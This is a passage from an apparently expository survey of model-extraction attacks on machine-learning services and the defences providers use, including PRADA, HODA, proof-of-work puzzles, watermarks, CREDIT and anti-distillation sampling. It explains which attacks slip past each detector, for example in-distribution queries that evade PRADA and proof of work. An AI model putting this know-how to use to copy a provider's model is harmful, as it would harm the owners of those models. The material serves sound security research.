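| ResNet-34, pretrained | 44% | 47% |

The surrogates trained on CINIC-10 repeated more of the victim's mistakes, but they were also less accurate. When the victim and surrogate both misclassified an image, they predicted the same wrong class between 67% and 75% of the time, whichever images the attacker had sent. The CINIC-10 surrogates may therefore have repeated more mistakes only because they got more of the difficult images wrong.

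### Two copies of one victim

In a Fashion-MNIST experiment, Jagielski and colleagues show how exactly an attacker with every advantage can copy a model. They trained several surrogates on the same outputs from one victim, so any disagreement between two surrogates about an image must come from randomness in training.

Training has three sources of randomness: the initial parameters are random, the images are processed in a random order, and the graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time. The last affects only rounding, but thousands of training steps can magnify the differences. Jagielski and colleagues controlled the first two by fixing the *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices.

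They trained ten models in each setting and compared their predictions on ordinary test images, adversarial versions of those images, and images of uniformly random pixels. They designed the adversarial images to fool the victim, changing each pixel by up to 25 of its 255 brightness levels.

| Inputs | Same starting point and data order | Same data order only | Same starting point only | Both different |
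|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Even with both seeds fixed, the models disagreed on more than 6% of test images. Fixing only one seed did not help, so an attacker who learned the victim's random starting point would gain nothing without also knowing the order of the training data.

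Agreement was highest on the most typical images of each class. Models are unlikely to disagree about a plain T-shirt, but they may classify a garment that resembles both a shirt and a coat differently. Random pixels and adversarial images are further from the training data, so the victim's answers have less influence on how a surrogate classifies them.

### What this implies for fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity on this task. Agreement between surrogates sets a looser limit by itself. Where two surrogates give different answers, at most one of them can match the victim. If they disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, their average fidelity therefore satisfies

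$$\text{average fidelity} \le 1 - \frac{d}{2}.$$

With 93.4% agreement, $d$ is 6.6% and the limit is 96.7%. The limit is 83.6% for the adversarial images and 80.1% for random pixels.

The lower figure of 93.4% follows from assuming that the victim is like one more run of the same training process, so that a surrogate should agree with it about as often as with another surrogate. This is reasonable here because the surrogates were trained on the victim's training images, and the victim's outputs on those images were probably close to the true labels.

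An attacker could reduce this disagreement without more queries by training several surrogates and having them vote. Suppose 70% of training runs would label an ambiguous garment "shirt" and 30% would label it "coat". A single surrogate agrees with the victim with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A large group would almost always vote "shirt" and agree with probability 0.70. Voting removes the randomness in the attacker's training but not in the victim's, so if this victim happened to learn "coat", the attacker can't tell from other images.

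The 93.4% figure also comes from one dataset, and surrogates have matched their victims more closely on easier tasks. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, cite the figure as a reason to look beyond attacks that train a surrogate. On other tasks, two runs should still agree most on typical inputs and least on inputs unlike the training data.

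Low agreement on adversarial images hinders reconnaissance but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker needs the victim to make some mistake, not necessarily the same one as the surrogate. Success depends heavily on the size of the alteration. When Oliynyk and colleagues used DeepFool's very small changes, between 0% and 16% of the altered images also fooled the victim. Pal and colleagues allowed much larger changes and fooled their CIFAR-10 victim with up to 86%.

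### Why more answers may not produce an exact copy

Research on knowledge distillation suggests that randomness is not the only obstacle to copying a model. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* reports that students often make very different predictions from their teachers, even when the students have the capacity to match them perfectly. This happens even though whoever runs the distillation controls both models and can use all of the teacher's probabilities.

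The study considers two explanations for why the student doesn't match the teacher. The training inputs may not determine how the teacher behaves on other inputs, so many different students fit them equally well. If so, more varied inputs would help. Or training may fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on the inputs it has seen, and more queries would not solve that problem.

In one experiment on CIFAR-100, enlarging the training set with synthetic images raised the student's fidelity to its teacher but lowered its accuracy on the test images. An attacker who sends more synthetic queries could get a more faithful copy that is worse at the task. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) also argues that a student can move closer to its teacher without improving at the task.

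An attacker who needs an exact copy can try to calculate the victim's weights instead of training a surrogate. Foerster and colleagues recovered a network with 16,721 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, in 98 minutes. These methods don't need in-distribution data, because the attacker calculates the inputs or draws them at random, but they need the network's raw scores at high precision and weights stored at high precision. In the earlier work that Foerster and colleagues built on, the largest recovered network had about 100,000 parameters and a single hidden layer, and recovering it took about three million queries. The CIFAR-10 victims in *Attackers Can Do Better* have between 5 million and 21 million parameters and return only hard labels.

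## What can a provider do about ordinary-looking queries?

A provider can do little to stop an attacker whose queries look like a customer's. Many defences rely on the attacker sending unusual inputs. Others make the service worse for everyone or help only after the theft. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues divide defences into detecting an attack, preventing it, proving ownership of a stolen copy, and combinations of these.

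### PRADA and the spacing of queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed detecting attackers by the distances between their queries. It measures how far each new image is from the customer's closest earlier image in the same predicted class. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to do the same. Some attackers make new queries by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, so many of their distances are nearly identical. Once a customer has sent 100 queries, PRADA tests how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

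On a digit classifier, PRADA detected one such attack after 120 queries, with no false alarms. The first 100 queries were natural images, and PRADA raised the alarm only after the attacker switched to altered ones. Juuti and colleagues simulated honest customers mostly by sending randomly chosen natural images. An attacker with an in-distribution pool does the same, so PRADA has no difference to detect. Even attacks that use unrelated natural images usually escape it. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) found that PRADA detected at most 4.4% of Knockoff Nets attacks.

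A stricter threshold flags more legitimate customers. For example, a self-driving car approaching a sign may send a series of unusually similar photographs of it. The threshold that caught all four attacks on a traffic-sign classifier also raised many false alarms on such series.

### HODA and the difficulty of queries

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' own defence, HODA, looks at how hard each image is to learn. The provider saves copies $f_0, f_1, \dots$ of the classifier at several points during training. An image's hardness is the number of the first copy from which the predicted class no longer changes:

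$$\text{hardness}(x)=\min\{h : f_j(x)=f_h(x)\ \text{for all } j>h\}.$$

If the first of five copies labels a photograph "yield" and the other four label it "stop", its hardness is 1. If only the last copy labels it "stop", its hardness is 4. HODA compares the mix of hardness values in a customer's queries with the mix for random in-distribution images, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much.

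With 11 saved copies, HODA detected every attack tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 victims within 100 queries, and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of simulated customers. The provider has to run all 11 on every query. With five copies, HODA detected 94% to 98% of the Knockoff Nets attacks after 100 queries.

These attackers sent either unrelated natural images or altered versions of a few in-distribution ones, because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues chose to focus on attackers with little or no in-distribution data. Their simulated customers sent random in-distribution images, as a MixMatch attacker with a well-matched pool would, so HODA should flag that attacker about as rarely as it flags a customer. An attacker who sends the victim's own training images, as in several laboratory attacks, might be easier to catch, because the provider could look for exact matches.

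### Changing the answers

A provider can easily return only the top label, but customers then lose the scores they could use to spot doubtful answers. This defense works best against queries unlike the victim's training data. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues sent CIFAR-10 images to a CIFAR-100 victim, withholding the probabilities cut the surrogate's accuracy from 51% to 23%. Ullah and Khojasteh's in-distribution attack on CIFAR-10 worked equally well with probabilities or only the top label.

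Giving wrong answers to in-distribution queries harms customers directly. If a 95% accurate classifier falsified a random 10% of its answers, customers would get the right label only 85.5% of the time. Some defences give wrong answers only when an input looks unfamiliar. This protects most customers, although Dziedzic and colleagues note that it still somewhat lowers the accuracy customers get. An attacker with a good pool of in-distribution inputs also gets mostly correct labels.

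Published comparisons of defences provide little evidence about such an attacker. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 to compare defences that change or withhold answers, but only against Knockoff Nets and an attack that alters a small set of images.

### Query limits and prices

Query limits and higher prices hurt heavy users more than efficient attackers. At $0.001 per query, the smallest MixMatch attack on CIFAR-10, which uses 250 queries, costs 25 cents. If the provider raised its price a hundredfold, the attacker would pay $25, while a customer with a million images would pay $100,000 instead of $1,000.

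### Calibrated proof of work

Dziedzic and colleagues' defence leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the user solve a computational puzzle before receiving a prediction. The server sends a string of text, and the user must find a suffix that makes the *hash* of the combined text, a scrambled code computed from it, begin with $k$ zero bits. The user has to try suffixes until one works, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, or about a thousand for $k = 10$ and a million for $k = 20$. The server can check a solution with a single calculation.

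The difficulty depends on the *privacy cost* of the user's queries, an estimate of how much the answers reveal about the training data. To calculate it, the provider splits the training data into parts, trains a separate "teacher" model on each, and has the teachers vote on every query. If $n_i$ teachers vote for class $i$ and class $i^*$ wins, the cost depends on

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq i^*}\text{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

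where $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise added to the votes and erfc is a function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as the winner's lead grows. The sum limits the probability that the noise would change the winner.

Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 teachers and $\sigma = 2$ for CIFAR-10. With those settings and three classes, a unanimous vote gives a score of almost zero, while a vote of 20 for stop, 18 for yield and 12 for speed limit gives 0.24. Querying a clear photograph of a stop sign therefore takes much less computation than querying a photograph of a kitchen on which the teachers disagree.

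The provider compares the user's total cost with the total expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. According to Dziedzic and colleagues' summary, puzzles make querying take up to twice as long for ordinary users and up to 100 times as long for attackers. The table shows the time needed with puzzles divided by the time needed without them.

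| User | Queries | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Random, in-distribution | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| MixMatch attacker | Random, in-distribution | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Jacobian attacker | A few in-distribution images and altered copies | 1.24 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
| Data-free attacker | Synthetic | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Knockoff Nets or Copycat CNN attacker | Other natural images | 289 | 40 | 161–174 |

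Dziedzic and colleagues chose the factor of two as a ceiling, and ordinary users stayed well below it. Some attacks took nearly 300 times as long, but the puzzles slowed MixMatch no more than they slowed an ordinary user. Its 8,000 CIFAR-10 queries took under three minutes with the puzzles, while 30,000 Knockoff Nets queries took about 24 hours and produced a less accurate surrogate.

The exponential penalty turns modest differences in privacy cost into long delays. After 9,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the Knockoff Nets attacker's total privacy cost was only 18% above the ordinary user's. Calculating the privacy cost also slows the provider down, making a batch of 64 images take four times as long to process on CIFAR-10 and nearly nine times as long on SVHN.

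This is a rare test of a defence against a semi-supervised attacker. The experiments on PRADA and HODA include no such attacker, and none of the three defences was tested against an attacker who first trained a self-supervised encoder on the pool. If that attacker queried random in-distribution images, the defence would probably slow them as little as it slows MixMatch, because it depends on the queries and not on how the attacker trains.

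### Does choosing the queries leave a trace?

Active learning might be easier to detect than random sampling. In Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' plot of CIFAR-10 images, easy images are mostly deep inside the clusters and hard ones at the borders. Active learning rules that pick the images a surrogate is least sure of should favour the borders, so the queries would be harder on average than a customer's. HODA's experiments don't include an attacker who chooses queries this way.

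Dziedzic and colleagues measured the privacy cost of active learning but don't report how much the puzzles slowed it. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the privacy cost grew at about the same rate as for random queries, so the delay would probably be small. On ImageNet, the privacy costs of active learning and random queries were easy to tell apart.

The size of the pool may explain part of the difference. If the CIFAR-10 attacker chose from the 10,000 test images, as the MixMatch attacker did, 9,000 queries would use up most of them and leave little room for selection. A real attacker with a large pool could be more selective and therefore easier to detect. But a provider who treated hard queries as suspicious would also flag customers who use the service mainly for images they can't classify themselves.

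### Proving ownership of a copy

A provider can also try to prove that a suspect model is a copy. A *watermark* is a secret pattern that the provider trains into the model, such as a set label for images carrying a hidden mark. If a suspect model reproduces the pattern, that is evidence of copying. *Dataset inference* looks for traces of the provider's training data. Training images usually lie further from a classifier's decision boundaries than new images do, and a copy can inherit this difference.

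Both methods require access to the suspect model, so they don't help if the attacker keeps the copy private. In-distribution attacks may also leave less evidence. If the victim supplied only labels that people could have provided, the copy may have inherited little that is specific to the victim.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, developed an ownership test with mathematical limits on its error rates. The owner adds random noise to the victim's internal feature vectors, then measures the *mutual information* between the victim's features and the suspect's, meaning how much one set reveals about the other. The noise puts an upper limit on this quantity for any model:

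$$I \le \frac{n\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the victim's features for two neighbouring inputs, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. CREDIT sets a threshold below this limit and classifies a suspect above the threshold as a copy. The limits on both kinds of error, accusing an independent model and missing a copy, shrink rapidly as the owner tests more inputs.

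The noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 94.7%. In Shen and colleagues' own reimplementation, a watermark designed to survive extraction lowered accuracy to 90.3%. CREDIT scored 100 on CIFAR-10 at separating copies from independent models, on a scale where 50 is chance. Four earlier methods scored between 41 and 80.

Shen and colleagues tested CREDIT against distillation and Knockoff-style random querying. The queries came from the victim's training set, so the test covers in-distribution attacks, but not semi-supervised or self-supervised ones. The limit on missed copies assumes a copy's mutual information with the victim is above the threshold. A surrogate that learned its features from unlabelled images and used the victim only for labels might not meet that condition. The independent models had different training setups, so the results don't show whether CREDIT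 would clear an honest competitor who trained a model on similar photographs.

### Protecting encoders

Services that return feature vectors are harder to protect. In their study of stolen encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues point out that customers may legitimately send almost any kind of image, so there is no clear standard for an unusual query. Proof of work is also hard to calibrate, because the privacy cost relies on votes for classes and an encoder has none. Dataset inference gave a much weaker signal for encoders than for classifiers, probably because encoders overfit their training data less. Adding noise to the vectors lowered performance by up to 10% for a stolen encoder and by 1% to 2% for legitimate users.

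Watermarking looked more promising. Dziedzic and colleagues trained an encoder so that its features revealed whether an image had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. An independently trained encoder did no better than chance on this test, while stolen ones did well enough to support a claim of ownership with 95% confidence. The owner has to retrain an existing encoder to add the watermark. The test could also wrongly identify an encoder as stolen if someone had trained it to predict rotations.

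### Defences for generative models

Language models give a provider more freedom to change the output, because many different wordings can be acceptable. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, used this freedom to make a model's written reasoning less useful as training data. The model chooses each next token $x$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_v(x)}{T}+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\right),$$

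where $p_v(x)$ is its usual probability for that token and $T$ is the temperature. The term $\Delta(x)$ estimates how much training on the token would worsen a stand-in student's performance on a chosen task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

In a test on maths problems, the protected model kept 70% accuracy, while training on its output made student models worse than before. Raising the temperature enough to have the same effect on the students reduced the model's accuracy to 20%. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that the protection may not last. They tested three strengths of protection, which reduced the protected model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and they consider even 10% probably too much for a commercial service.

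Later work has tried other ways to balance protection and quality. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher model's reasoning and reports that student models' accuracy on a general knowledge test fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also judge a defence by how fluent and usable the reasoning remains.

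*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the quality of each answer unchanged. The system uses the same random numbers to answer similar requests from different accounts, so someone collecting answers through many accounts gets less varied training data. An individual customer still receives ordinary, independent samples. One language model solved 43.6% of a set of school maths problems before training, 73.4% after training on normally sampled answers, and 62.7% after training on answers collected under the defence.

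Diao and colleagues tested the method on image generation, maths and code. It wouldn't protect an ordinary image classifier, which always gives the same photograph the same label and so has no randomness to share between accounts.
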